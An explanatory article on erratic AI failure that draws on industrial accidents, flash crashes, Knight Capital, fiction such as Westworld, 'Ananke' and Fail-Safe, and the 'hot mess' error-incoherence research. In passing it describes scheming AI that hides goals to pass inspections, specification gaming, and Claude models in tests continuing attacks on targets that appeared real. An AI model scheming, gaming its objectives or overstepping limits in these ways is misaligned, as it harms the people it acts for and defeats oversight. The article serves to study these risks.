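# Catastrophe scenarios in which AI is erratic rather than scheming

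## What erratic failure means, and its two models: the industrial accident and the flash crash

Catastrophe scenarios about artificial intelligence (AI) fall roughly into those where the system acts deliberately and those where it does not. An AI system that runs a chemical plant could fail in either way. In the first scenario, it has acquired a goal its developers never gave it, hides that goal, passes every inspection and waits until nobody can stop it. In the second, it has no such goal. It runs the plant well for eleven months, then one night opens a valve that it had kept shut on every similar night, and nobody can afterwards find a purpose for the act.

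Erratic failure is harm from AI behaviour that varies unpredictably from one run or situation to the next and serves no stable goal. Most stories of AI catastrophe are instead about scheming, in which an AI deliberately and secretly pursues a goal its developers did not intend. People who write about erratic failure tend to reason from two older kinds of disaster in which no machine had any intentions, the industrial accident and the stock-market flash crash.

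In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers met a modest version of the plant story with adaptive controllers, devices that keep adjusting their own model of the machinery they control. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes the fault, which was called bursting. An adaptive controller estimates a few numbers, called coefficients, that express how the machinery responds to commands. While everything is calm, the incoming signal carries too little information to pin these numbers down, and they drift. After a long quiet spell, they have drifted so far that the controller begins to swing the process back and forth. The swings provide enough information for the controller to correct its estimates, and calm returns. An operator who did not know the mechanism would have seen a reliable machine go haywire and then recover for no visible reason. The designers could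 not predict the fault either, since it appeared only when the controller ran the real plant. The behavior was not random, and was unpredictable only in the sense that the people in charge could not foresee it.

### Neighbouring kinds of failure

A machine can do harm by openly and consistently pursuing the wrong goal. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter (Grey and Segerie, 2025), classifies this as specification gaming, in which a system finds an unexpected way to follow the letter of its instructions while defeating their purpose. A warehouse program that ships empty boxes because it is scored on the number of parcels shipped would do so every day until someone changed the scoring. This regularity distinguishes specification gaming from erratic failure and makes it much easier to catch.

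Reckless task pursuit is when an AI persists with its assigned task past limits it had reason to recognise, without a hidden goal of its own. In September 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reviewed tests in which it had told Claude that it was working in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet, and the models continued their attacks despite signs that the targets were real. Anthropic uses "reckless" in a similar sense, for a model that ignores explicit or common-sense safety constraints, according to the summary *Reckless Agentic Behavior*. A reckless system has a stable goal, the task, so its conduct may be fairly predictable once somebody has seen it.

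Erratic failure differs from plain mediocrity in degree. A translation program that garbles one legal clause in twenty is a poor tool, but its owner knows the error rate and hires a proofreader. The distinction seems to depend on whether people have planned for the errors, so erratic failure, oddly, requires a system that has been good enough for long enough that people stop checking it.

Three works on AI risk use "accidental" to mean unintended, so a program that follows a bad objective with complete regularity can still cause an accident in their sense. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that an AI catastrophe requires no hostility or intention to harm, and their "accidental catastrophe" includes cases where the system optimises successfully and that success causes the failure. Grey and Segerie treat accidents as a separate amplifier that worsens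 all of their main categories of risk, which are misuse, misalignment and systemic risk. Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed the 92 incidents then in a public database of AI failures, found some degree of malicious intent in eight, and concluded that most AI incidents happen by accident. Because accidents in this sense need not involve erratic behaviour, a count of them is weak evidence of how erratic AI systems are.

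### The industrial accident

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the standard theory of industrial accidents in the 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. A normal accident is one that a complex, tightly coupled system produces through its own design. Perrow observes in a later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, that every part of a system can fail, including its designs, procedures and operators. Engineers therefore add alarms, buffers and backups. But occasionally two or more small failures interact in a way that no designer anticipated, bypassing the safeguards and confusing the operators.

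For this to bring down the whole system, two conditions must hold. The first is what Perrow calls interactive complexity. The parts sit close together, share components and feed back into one another, and operators can observe their state only indirectly, so failures can combine in unforeseen ways. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another has this property, whereas on an assembly line a fault in the middle does not interact with a fault near the end. The second condition is tight coupling. Steps must follow in a fixed order and without delay, there is little slack in supplies or staff, and nobody can improvise a substitute, so trouble in one place spreads before anyone can isolate it. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can find another lecturer or reverse a bad decision next term. Nuclear power plants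 are both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow calls accidents in such systems "normal" because they are an inescapable property of the system, even if they happen very rarely.

The theory grew out of the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of its Unit 2 reactor stopped, probably because water had leaked into the air lines that operated some valves. The same leak had occurred at least twice before. Without the pumped water, the steam generators could not carry enough heat away from the reactor, so the reactor's own cooling water grew hotter and expanded. A relief valve opened to let off the pressure, and eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the reactor shut itself down as designed. Backup pumps started, but closed valves on both backup lines blocked the water for eight minutes.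 The relief valve should have closed as the pressure dropped, 13 seconds after the pumps stopped, but it stuck open.

A light on the control panel correctly showed that the electric power which opened the valve was off, but the operators wrongly took it to mean that the valve had shut. Cooling water kept escaping. The reactor vessel had no gauge for its water level, because in normal operation it was always full. The crew relied instead on the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the vessel, and that level was rising because steam bubbles forming in the reactor were pushing water into it. They had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, so when emergency pumps began adding about 1,000 gallons a minute, they switched one off and throttled the other to less than a tenth of that flow. Within minutes about a hundred alarms had gone off. An hour later the main coolant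 pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water, and the crew, again following their training, turned them off too. The top of the core ran dry. The leak had lasted two hours and 22 minutes when someone finally closed a second valve behind the stuck one at 6:22 a.m., and more than half of the core melted.

For the public, the Three Mile Island accident was a near miss, a failure that could have caused serious harm but did not. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the roughly two million people nearby received an average of about one millirem of extra radiation, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, and the releases had no detectable effect on health.

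Perrow counts four failures in the chain that led to the Three Mile Island accident. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the plant could easily have coped with any one of them alone. But the accident may not be as clean an example as its fame suggests. In Perrow's ideal case nobody does anything seriously wrong, but he writes that people at every level of the company did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. The NRC also lists worker errors alongside design problems and equipment malfunctions. Perrow argues that greater effort would not have been enough, because a system of this kind would have produced an accident eventually.

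Perrow's own views make his theory an awkward basis for catastrophe scenarios. He holds that the Challenger space shuttle explosion, the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl explosion and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not normal accidents, because designers, managers and workers made large and avoidable mistakes in all of them. He also thinks that catastrophes are hard to produce. Bhopal killed at least 4,000 people because a large volume of poison escaped near a dense population that had no warning. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential, but the other conditions were absent each time. If this carries over to AI, a plausible disaster scenario needs unlucky circumstances as well as a malfunction.

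A rival school, high reliability theory, studies organisations that operate dangerous machinery for long periods without a major accident, and attributes their record to training, redundancy and safety culture. Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system and, according to Perrow, found high reliability theory the weaker. Williams and Yampolskiy favour a reconciliation by Shrivastava and colleagues, which emphasises change over time. In this account, crews are careful at first, but shortcuts accumulate while nothing goes wrong, until an emergency demands the close coordination that everyone has let slip. Shrivastava and colleagues add that the inevitability of an accident hardly matters in practice if the expected wait for it is longer than the working life of the system.

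### The flash crash

A flash crash is a sudden collapse that automated systems cause by reacting to one another faster than people can intervene. The name comes from the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within about 36 minutes with no news to explain it. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated together. Their findings, part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, came out on 30 September 2010. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official sequence of events at length and adds measurements from the trading records.

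The market was already unsettled that day. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it held. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 index, and traders look to it first for the price of the US stock market as a whole. The company used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time.

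That rule creates a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon wanted to sell them, and every resale counted as volume. Over the 36 minutes, volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. A program that sells a fixed 9% of volume sells eight times as fast when volume is eight times as high, even if much of the increase comes from computers trading the same contracts back and forth. Other traders bought the cheaper futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

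By 2:45:28 p.m., buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts were left in the E-mini, less than 1% of the depth at the start of the day. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for CME, which runs the exchange, described a final drop of 12.75 index points, a little over 1%, in about half a second, as several traders sold only 1,100 contracts between them. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds (regulators introduced wider halts of this kind after 2010). When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to climb. The E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes, and it rose 6.4% in the next 23. Some individual shares kept falling after the futures had turned. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

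The cause of the crash is still disputed. The official report traced the chain of events back to the mutual fund's program. CME objected that the 75,000 contracts were legitimate hedges, that they made up 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program ran, and that market sentiment was clear well before the program started. Other analysts blamed currency movements, a large purchase of options that pay out when prices fall, or firms that flooded the exchanges with quotes to slow their rivals' computers. In 2015 US authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, and alleged that these had contributed to the crash.

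Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that the fast traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. The traders' computers tend to take the last contracts available at a given price just before the price moves. On a calm day this speeds up price changes slightly, but in a falling market it leaves slower participants with losses, including the market makers who would normally steady prices. Those losses give them a reason to keep their holdings too small to absorb a shock. The researchers could not estimate this effect directly, because the CFTC closed academic access to the data after their first results appeared. Most of these accounts disagree about what first pushed the market down, but there is much less disagreement that many unrelated programs turned the fall into a collapse.

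### Knight Capital, a crash from one faulty deployment

Two years later, Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, produced a burst of senseless trading on its own. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the causes to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter that had signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and they did not retest the old code. In July 2012 they wrote new software that reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician copied this software to only seven of eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

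When the market opened on 1 August 2012, seven of the servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the switch activated Power Peg, which could no longer register that an order was complete and so kept sending more. In about 45 minutes, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades for 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It lost more than $460 million. In 37 of those stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume. Before the opening, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but no one acted on them. Staff then looked for the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg there as well. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, the SEC (2013) announced.

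According to the SEC, a simple double-check could have averted all this, which would make it an ordinary, preventable accident in Perrow's terms. But the missed server did damage only in combination with abandoned code, a relocated counter and a recycled switch, none of which had caused trouble by itself. That looks much like the interaction Perrow describes, so both descriptions seem right. The SEC also noted that Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its desks carried on trading with leftover test data. The firm fixed that fault without asking what else might go wrong. Such narrow repairs work well against recurring faults but offer little protection against failures unlike earlier ones.

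### What the accidents and the crashes have in common

None of these events required anyone to intend a disaster. People were careless at Three Mile Island and at Knight, and Sarao may have broken the law in 2010, but a trader who places false orders wants a profitable price move and has no particular use for a market crash. The trouble also spread faster than people could understand it. The Three Mile Island crew cut off most of the emergency water within five minutes of the first fault, and the worst of the E-mini's fall took half a second. The people on site at Knight and Three Mile Island made things worse by taking steps that were sensible given what they could see.

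Most of the individual parts also did what they were built to do. The relief valve is the obvious exception, though a stuck valve is a common fault. The panel light correctly showed the state of the power supply. The mutual fund's program sold its 9%, and Knight's eighth server responded to the switch as its old code required.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because no machine in these cases was itself erratic. The selling program would have placed the same orders if given the same market again, and the unpredictability came from the system as a whole. AI systems can fail this way too, and Williams and Yampolskiy expect more normal accidents as AI components make systems harder for their operators to understand. But unlike a relief valve or a selling program, a present-day AI model can also respond differently to the same request on different attempts. Researchers call the share of its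 error that varies in this way error incoherence. An erratic catastrophe could therefore begin inside one unreliable machine in a simple setting, or in the interactions among many machines that each behave consistently.

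## Machines that break down in fiction: Westworld, Ananke and Fail-Safe

Fiction writers imagined disasters caused by malfunctioning machines long before anyone measured error incoherence in an AI model. In "Ananke" (1971), a short story by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, a single badly trained computer wrecks the ship it is landing. In *Westworld* (1973), a film written and directed by Michael Crichton, faults spread among the robots of an amusement park. In *Fail-Safe*, a 1962 novel by the political scientists Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler that Sidney Lumet filmed in 1964, a small electrical fault sends American bombers to Moscow. In all three stories, machines kill people without plotting to, and someone had reason to worry beforehand.

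### Westworld

The film Westworld takes place in 1983 at Delos, a resort where guests pay $1,000 a day to live among robots that look almost exactly like people. Its three parts imitate ancient Rome, medieval Europe and the American West. Guests may seduce the robots or fight them to the death. The guns do not fire at living bodies. Peter Martin and John Blane are guests at the resort. Peter twice shoots a robot called the Gunslinger, and each time technicians repair it and send it back.

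In *Westworld*, robots begin to break down more often than the engineers had planned for, first in Roman World and Medieval World. At a staff meeting, the Chief Supervisor compares the pattern to an infectious disease spreading from one part of the resort to the next. A colleague finds it hard to believe in a disease of machinery. The supervisor answers that these robots are almost as complicated as living organisms, that other computers designed some of them, and that "we don't know exactly how they work."

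A robot rattlesnake then bites John, and a robot serving girl in Medieval World refuses a guest's advances. The staff know about these faults but keep the resort open. Crichton later complained that everyone remembered the robot running amok, when the film was at least as much about the scene in which the staff discuss closing the park. Crichton said the staff "just didn't really think it was really going to happen" and that the film's real target was corporate greed. Greed is probably only part of why they kept the park open. The engineers had expected breakdowns from the day it opened and had a routine for repairing them, so each new fault looked like another problem they knew how to handle.

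Then a robot knight kills a guest in a sword fight, and the supervisors cut the power to the whole park. The robots keep running on reserve power, but the control room doors need electricity to open, so the staff are trapped inside and suffocate. The engineers had apparently never considered that the emergency shutdown and their own way out depended on the same supply. Perrow calls this kind of hidden connection interactive complexity. Like the crew at Three Mile Island, the supervisors do harm by taking a step that seems sensible given what they know. The sequel, *Futureworld* (1976), puts the toll at more than 50 guests killed and 95 staff killed or wounded.

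*Westworld* gives a thin account of how machines fail. Vincent Canby complained in the *New York Times* that Crichton could offer no better explanation than an epidemic of "central mechanism psychosis". The film never explains how the malfunction spreads from one machine to another, or why the safeguard in the guns stops working at the same time as everything else.

The Gunslinger is also hard to classify as erratic. It kills John and then hunts Peter through all three worlds. When Peter throws acid in its face, it switches to tracking him by heat. A robot with scrambled controls ought to wander off or fall over, but this one pursues a single man very competently. Crichton leaves the explanation open, but the robot may still be playing the part its makers gave it, a gunfighter who wants a duel, and have lost only the limits that kept the duel harmless. Its behaviour would then be consistent,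 and the erratic failure would be that of the park as a whole.

### "Ananke"

"Ananke" has a much better explanation for its machine's breakdown. It is the tenth and last of Lem's stories about Pirx, a space pilot of ordinary abilities and good sense. In many of the earlier stories a component fails, as when a fly short-circuits the controls in one and a meteor damages a mining robot's brain in another, but the ship's computer in "Ananke" has no broken part.

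In "Ananke", Pirx is on Mars when the *Ariel*, a ship of the newest type, crashes on landing. He joins the investigating committee and begins to suspect the people who prepared the ship's computer. According to Culture.pl's *Tales of Pirx the Pilot*, a retired commander named Cornelius had overseen the new software's trials. Pirx had once served under him and remembered a perfectionist who tormented his crew over trivial details. Cornelius had lost his command when doctors found that he had an obsessive-compulsive personality. A Polish name for the condition, ananke syndrome, gives the story its title. Cornelius's new employers thought that such a meticulous man would make a good trainer.

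Cornelius trained the computer by setting it tasks in the same spirit in which he had run his ships. It learned to carry out many checks that had little to do with flying safely. None of these checks, such as reading a gauge a second time, was a mistake in itself. But a computer can do only so much in a second, and a ship cannot pause its landing while the computer finishes.

Some invented figures show how such a habit can stay hidden. Suppose that the computer can perform 1,000 operations a second and has learned to do everything three times. In open space the ship needs 50 operations a second, so the habit raises the load to 150, and nobody notices. The descent needs 400, which the habit raises to 1,200. That is 200 more than the computer can perform, so a backlog of unfinished work grows every second, and soon the computer is steering by out-of-date readings. In the story the overload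 is far greater. At the decisive moment, the work Cornelius had trained the computer to do comes to many times its capacity, and the ship crashes.

An engineer who examined the *Ariel*'s circuits would have found them in order. Tests with a light load would have been misleading, because a computer that double-checks its work looks safer than one that does not. The adaptive controllers that Williams and Yampolskiy describe failed after long quiet spells, whereas this computer fails when it is busiest, but in both cases the operators could not tell from steady performance in easy conditions what would happen in others. The crash seemed erratic to the people on the ground, who saw a reliable machine go wrong for no apparent reason, but somebody who knew both Cornelius and the computer's limits could have predicted it. The same fault would have turned up in any other computer Cornelius had trained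 in the same way.

The warning signs were in a medical file and in the memories of the men who had served under Cornelius. Nobody acted on them because his employers considered his compulsiveness a qualification. They seem never to have asked whether a machine could pick up his compulsion along with his thoroughness.

Lem came back to this idea often. *The Uncanny Robots of Pilot Pirx* (Oramus, 2016) discusses four other stories from the series and cites the critic Jerzy Jarzębski, who holds that Lem's robots are destroyed by human traits their makers passed on unintentionally. One robot, for example, dies climbing a cliff to test itself. But Lem also wrote about a scheming machine in "The Inquest". An android named Calder hides among a human crew and arranges an accident that would kill the people and leave only androids able to save the ship. Pirx survives because he hesitates and doesn't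 give the order Calder's plan depends on. Hesitating would not have helped aboard the *Ariel*, because its computer had no plan to disrupt.

Lem blames people rather than machines. Zipp (2013), in *Tales of Pirx the Pilot*, quotes the end of an earlier story, "Terminus", in which Lem writes of the innocence of machines and treats the legend of the golem, an artificial man who rises against his maker, as a lie that guilty people tell. In "Ananke", the blame falls mainly on one man, Cornelius. Pirx sends him the message "Thou Art the Man", the title of an Edgar Allan Poe detective story that he knows Cornelius has read, and signs it as a member of the committee. Cornelius accepts responsibility for the deaths and shoots himself. This is a harsh verdict, since he meant no harm and could hardly help his condition. Lem blames the people who knew about that condition and hired him to train the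 computer less, though on the facts of the story they look at least as responsible.

### Fail-Safe

The novel *Fail-Safe* came out on 22 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, and is set in 1967. American air defence detects an unidentified aircraft near Greenland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC) bombers fly to their "fail-safe" points, which they may pass only with an order to attack. The aircraft turns out to be an off-course airliner. The bombers head back, except for one squadron of six, which flies on towards Moscow.

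The cause is a blown condenser, a small part that stores electric charge, in one of six machines at SAC headquarters in Omaha. Its failure switches on a red light in a box in the squadron commander's cockpit. The numbers in the box match the secret codes the crew carry, so the order passes every test they can apply.

A radio call could still have corrected the mistake, but Soviet jamming blocks the radio at the critical moment. By the time it stops, the crew have passed the point after which their orders forbid them to obey a spoken recall. The rule is a sound precaution, because an enemy could imitate a voice. In the film, the commander follows it and refuses to listen to the President and then to his own wife. The rule, the blown condenser and the jamming together make the mistake almost impossible to reverse.

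In the film, an electronics manufacturer visiting Omaha warns in general terms that complex systems are more prone to accidents, but the officers do not share the worry. According to Kirkus Reviews in 1962, the Pentagon, the White House and SAC all believed that the safeguards worked and that no bomber would pass the line without the President's order. Unlike the supervisors at Delos, the officers have no earlier faults to investigate before the serious one.

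The President helps the Soviet forces shoot down the American bombers, which appals some of his own officers, but Moscow is still destroyed. To convince the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the attack was an accident, the President promises to destroy New York in return, and he keeps the promise even though his wife is visiting the city.

### Was the accident credible?

Sidney Hook, a philosopher at New York University, thought *Fail-Safe* was dangerous nonsense. He called the novel "intellectually scandalous" in a *New Leader* review, which he expanded into a booklet, *The Fail-Safe Fallacy*. Kenneth Stern, another philosopher at the university, summarized the argument in a 1964 exchange of letters with Brustein. Stern argued that the novel spread the idea that a bomber could start a war because American strategy lacked a certain precaution, when the strategy in fact included it.

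*Time* magazine, which quoted Hook with approval, reported that SAC had no such machines in Omaha and no such box in its cockpits. Its bombers flew singly to separate points and had to turn back unless each pilot received a spoken order to go on. Only the President could authorise that order, which consisted of several coded messages that people at several levels of command had to confirm. If communications failed, the bombers would therefore come home, and *Time* concluded that Burdick and Wheeler had reversed the fail-safe principle.

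That conclusion goes too far, even on *Time*'s own summary of the plot. The bombers in the novel attack because a faulty machine has sent them a positive order with the right codes, and a rule that silence means "go home" does not protect against a false "go". The separate confirmations by several people do protect against one, and *Time* had a point there, since one blown condenser could not have imitated them all.

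Hook also criticized a sentence in the introduction to *Fail-Safe*, in which Burdick and Wheeler admitted that the accident might not happen in the way they described, "but the laws of probability assure us that ultimately it will occur." Hook (1964) replied to critics that the novel had been presented as sober truth, and that his review had exposed its claim that accidental war was inescapable.

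Hook was right on this point. If the chance of an accidental war is the same small number *p* every year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one such war in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as *n* grows. With *p* at 1%, it is about 40% after 50 years and 87% after 200. But the laws of probability don't require *p* to stay constant. If engineers learned enough to halve the risk every year, starting from 1%, the total chance of an accidental war would stay below 2% for ever.

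Hook also feared the novel's political effects. He predicted in his booklet that hysteria over accidental war could weaken American defences and embolden the Communists. Robert Brustein, whose review of the film *Dr. Strangelove* had started the quarrel, quoted this passage in his reply to Hook and to a letter from Josephson, Pickard and colleagues. Brustein thought it absurd to bring such arguments against a piece of cheap entertainment, which, he wrote, nobody except Hook had taken seriously. That is hard to believe, since the novel sold 280,000 copies within months and was presented as true.

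Brians, a historian of nuclear fiction, later offered a better defence in *Nuclear Holocausts*. Brians grants that critics can rebut the technical details of any such novel and that any particular accidental war is extremely unlikely, but argues that readers are horrified that one is possible at all. Brians also finds *Fail-Safe* fairly convincing about what happens after the fault, when two governments on full alert have every reason to distrust each other.

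Evidence from the time could support either side. *Accidental War*, by Goldstein and Miller, cites a newspaper report of April 1962 in which SAC's commander explained that he had not alerted the President during an alarm because he suspected a signal failure in the attack-warning system. It also mentions 50 known failures involving nuclear weapons, none of which had set off a nuclear explosion. Hook could have pointed out that the commander's judgement worked and that there was no nuclear explosion. A pessimist could have answered that the equipment had still failed and that the outcome depended on one man's suspicion. False alarms continued in later decades, and some briefly raised the threat of nuclear war, according to The Nation's *Eric Schlosser and the Illusion of Nuclear Weapons Safety*. These were mostly faults in the equipment that detects an attack, whereas Burdick and Wheeler had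 put theirs in the equipment that orders one. They seem to have been wrong about the mechanism but right that a technical fault could bring a nuclear power close to a terrible decision.

### Pursuit, investigation and decision

A broken machine makes a weak antagonist, so each author had to find something else for the audience to follow. In *Westworld*, Crichton chose a pursuit. It works well as cinema, largely because of Yul Brynner's Gunslinger, but a pursuer has to want to catch someone, so the second half of the film drifts towards a story about a machine with intentions, which the first half had avoided. Gene Siskel, who admired the first half, called the second an "illogical and meandering chase story". Robert Harris's novel *The Fear Index* drifts in the same direction, as its trading program acquires a will of its own.

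Lem put the disaster near the beginning of "Ananke" and made the story an investigation. This suits a technical failure, since the interesting question is why it happened, and it leaves more room for explanation than a chase would. The drawback is a lack of action. In its review of *More Tales of Pirx the Pilot*, the 1982 collection that includes "Ananke", Kirkus Reviews found the two long stories pedantic and hardly fiction at all. Lem also ends by identifying a culprit, as detective stories do, though the man did not know he had done anything wrong.

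The machine drops out of *Fail-Safe* early, and the drama lies in a decision. *Dr. Strangelove*, released the same year as Lumet's film, shows how little of the later plot depends on the malfunction. In that film a deranged general sends the bombers on purpose, and the American president still spends much of the story on the phone to Moscow trying to stop them. The technical cause does change what the two leaders have to discuss. OpEdNews quotes a congressman in the novel who realizes that everything depends on whether the President can persuade Khrushchev that it was an accident. The president in *Dr. Strangelove* can at least name the man responsible, but the President in *Fail-Safe* can only point to a blown condenser in Omaha that Khrushchev cannot inspect, so he offers to bomb New York.

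## The "hot mess" scenario and the measurements behind it

In March 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued in an online essay that AI systems were likely to fail erratically, and he tried to support the prediction with data.

Sohl-Dickstein was arguing against the best-known story of AI catastrophe, in which the owner of a paperclip company tells a superintelligent machine to make as many paperclips as possible, and the machine overthrows governments and covers the Earth in factories to do it. Such a machine has to be extremely intelligent, but it also has to direct everything it does towards one goal, which he called supercoherence. Writers on AI risk mostly assumed that extreme intelligence would bring supercoherence with it. He doubted this because people, the most intelligent creatures on the planet, pursue conflicting goals, change their minds and sabotage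 themselves. Language models seemed to him no more coherent. When one did something strange, it was almost never following some other clear goal, and a small change in the wording of the request could lead to quite different behaviour.

Sohl-Dickstein's alternative, which he called the hot mess theory, is that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He thought the dangers of an incoherent AI would resemble industrial accidents or misinformation more than a takeover, and that people would notice the incoherence early.

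### Ranking crows, companies and chatbots

Coherence had no accepted measure, so Sohl-Dickstein asked people for their opinions. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) restates the design. Four people listed machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and human institutions, 60 entities in all. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. One of the five had also written a list, so 14 people took part.

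The first group was told to judge each entity's capability and to ignore how well the entity used it. The second group was asked one question in three wordings: how well the entity's behaviour could be explained as an attempt to "optimize a single fixed utility function" (to get as much as possible of one unchanging thing), how well the behaviour fit a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being a hot mess that undermined itself. No one ranked both qualities, and Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the raters his hypothesis.

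Within each category (living creatures, institutions and AI models), when one group of raters ranked an entity as more intelligent, the other group tended to rank it as less coherent. The raters considered AI models far less coherent than living creatures of the same estimated intelligence.

Sohl-Dickstein described the survey as a pilot study. The raters all knew him, and all had or were working towards a doctorate. They largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, which suggests that they understood the question differently. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM's critique on the forum LessWrong, made a similar point. The first two wordings of the question are about whether an entity wants one fairly simple thing, but the third is about whether its parts work against each other. A company with a thousand unrelated projects would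 do badly on the first two even if the projects never clashed. Sohl-Dickstein also raised the possibility that people call an animal incoherent when they just don't understand it, in which case a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone. The survey is weak evidence of how intelligent systems behave, though it is decent evidence of how some scientists think about intelligence.

### Bias, variance and a distracted reactor operator

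Sohl-Dickstein and four colleagues later used measurements instead of opinions. They did the work in the summer of 2025 under a fellowship programme at Anthropic and published it in February 2026. In the accompanying blog post, Hägele and colleagues briefly describe a scenario in which an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

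The AI in this story has the right goal and fails to stick to it. To find out whether real models fail in this way, Hägele and colleagues used a standard piece of statistics. When a model attempts the same task many times, part of its error repeats on every attempt (bias) and part changes between attempts (variance). If one measures error as the squared distance from the right answer, the parts add up exactly:

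error = bias² + variance

Error incoherence is the share of the total that is variance:

error incoherence = variance / error

Suppose the right answer is 10. Model A answers 7 every time. Its average answer is 3 too low, so its bias² is 9, and its variance and incoherence are both 0. Model B answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half. Each answer is still off by 3, so the squared error is again 9, but the average answer is exactly right. Model B therefore has a bias of 0, a variance of 9 and an incoherence of 1. Anyone who knows Model A's bias can correct its answers by adding 3, but nobody can tell in advance whether Model B's answer will be too high or too low.

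Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model improves. If a larger model cuts bias² from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, total error drops from 10 to 3, but incoherence rises from 0.4 to 0.67.

On a single pass-or-fail test, a model's incoherence score depends only on how often it fails. If it fails on a fraction *p* of its attempts, its error is *p*, its bias² is *p*² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so its incoherence is 1 − *p*. A model that fails one time in twenty gets 0.95, whatever the reason for the failures. The score is more informative over many tests, because models with the same overall failure rate can get different scores. A model that fails the same tenth of the tests every time gets 0, while one that fails every test a tenth of the time gets 0.9.

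### What Hägele and colleagues found

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of openly available Chinese models. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They also tried to fix 500 real software bugs from the SWE-bench collection and answered questions about topics such as being switched off. Each model made at least 30 attempts at each question or fix. On the multiple-choice tests, the commercial models could express doubt by giving a probability for every option instead of guessing.

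The most consistent result is that the models were more incoherent on longer work. Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by the average length of the reasoning the models wrote before answering, divided them into equal groups and calculated each group's incoherence, which rose with length in every case. In the software repairs, incoherence rose with the number of actions. o3-mini's incoherence started lowest and rose fastest there, while o4-mini's started higher and rose more slowly. When asked about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two available answers on almost every attempt, though this was one of the most variable examples in the set.

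Long reasoning could be a sign of a hard question, so Hägele and colleagues compared the longer half of the attempts at each question with the shorter half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but the longer attempts were much more incoherent. By contrast, giving a model a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

The comparison within each question may not settle the matter. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, also on LessWrong, attributes the scatter to the questions rather than the models. For many questions, a short plausible argument can lead to only one or two of the answers, whereas a long one could justify several. Long attempts would then scatter more, whoever made them. If this is right, the result is weaker evidence about how AI models work. The explanation matters less for accident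 scenarios, since scattered decisions would harm a plant's owner whatever their cause.

Incoherence did not change consistently with model size. In the Qwen3 family, which ranges up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), larger models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Their incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the trend was noisy. Bias shrank at a similar rate on all questions, but variance shrank much more slowly on hard ones and so made up more of the remaining error. RobertM accuses the paper of selective emphasis because its abstract highlights the settings in which larger models were more incoherent. Google's Gemma 3 models, for instance, became less incoherent with size on four of five groups of questions. The complaint seems fair, although the abstract does say that the effect depends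 on the experiment.

Variance's share of the error rose most clearly with model size on an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small models (about 47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables. The bowl was much steeper in some directions than in others. After training on 20,000 such walks, each model took 2,048 steps by itself from each of 4,096 starting points, and any mistake affected all later steps. The larger models ended closer to the bottom, and their bias shrank much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues infer that the models learned where to go before they learned to get there reliably. The models chose their steps without randomness, so the variance came entirely from the different starting points.

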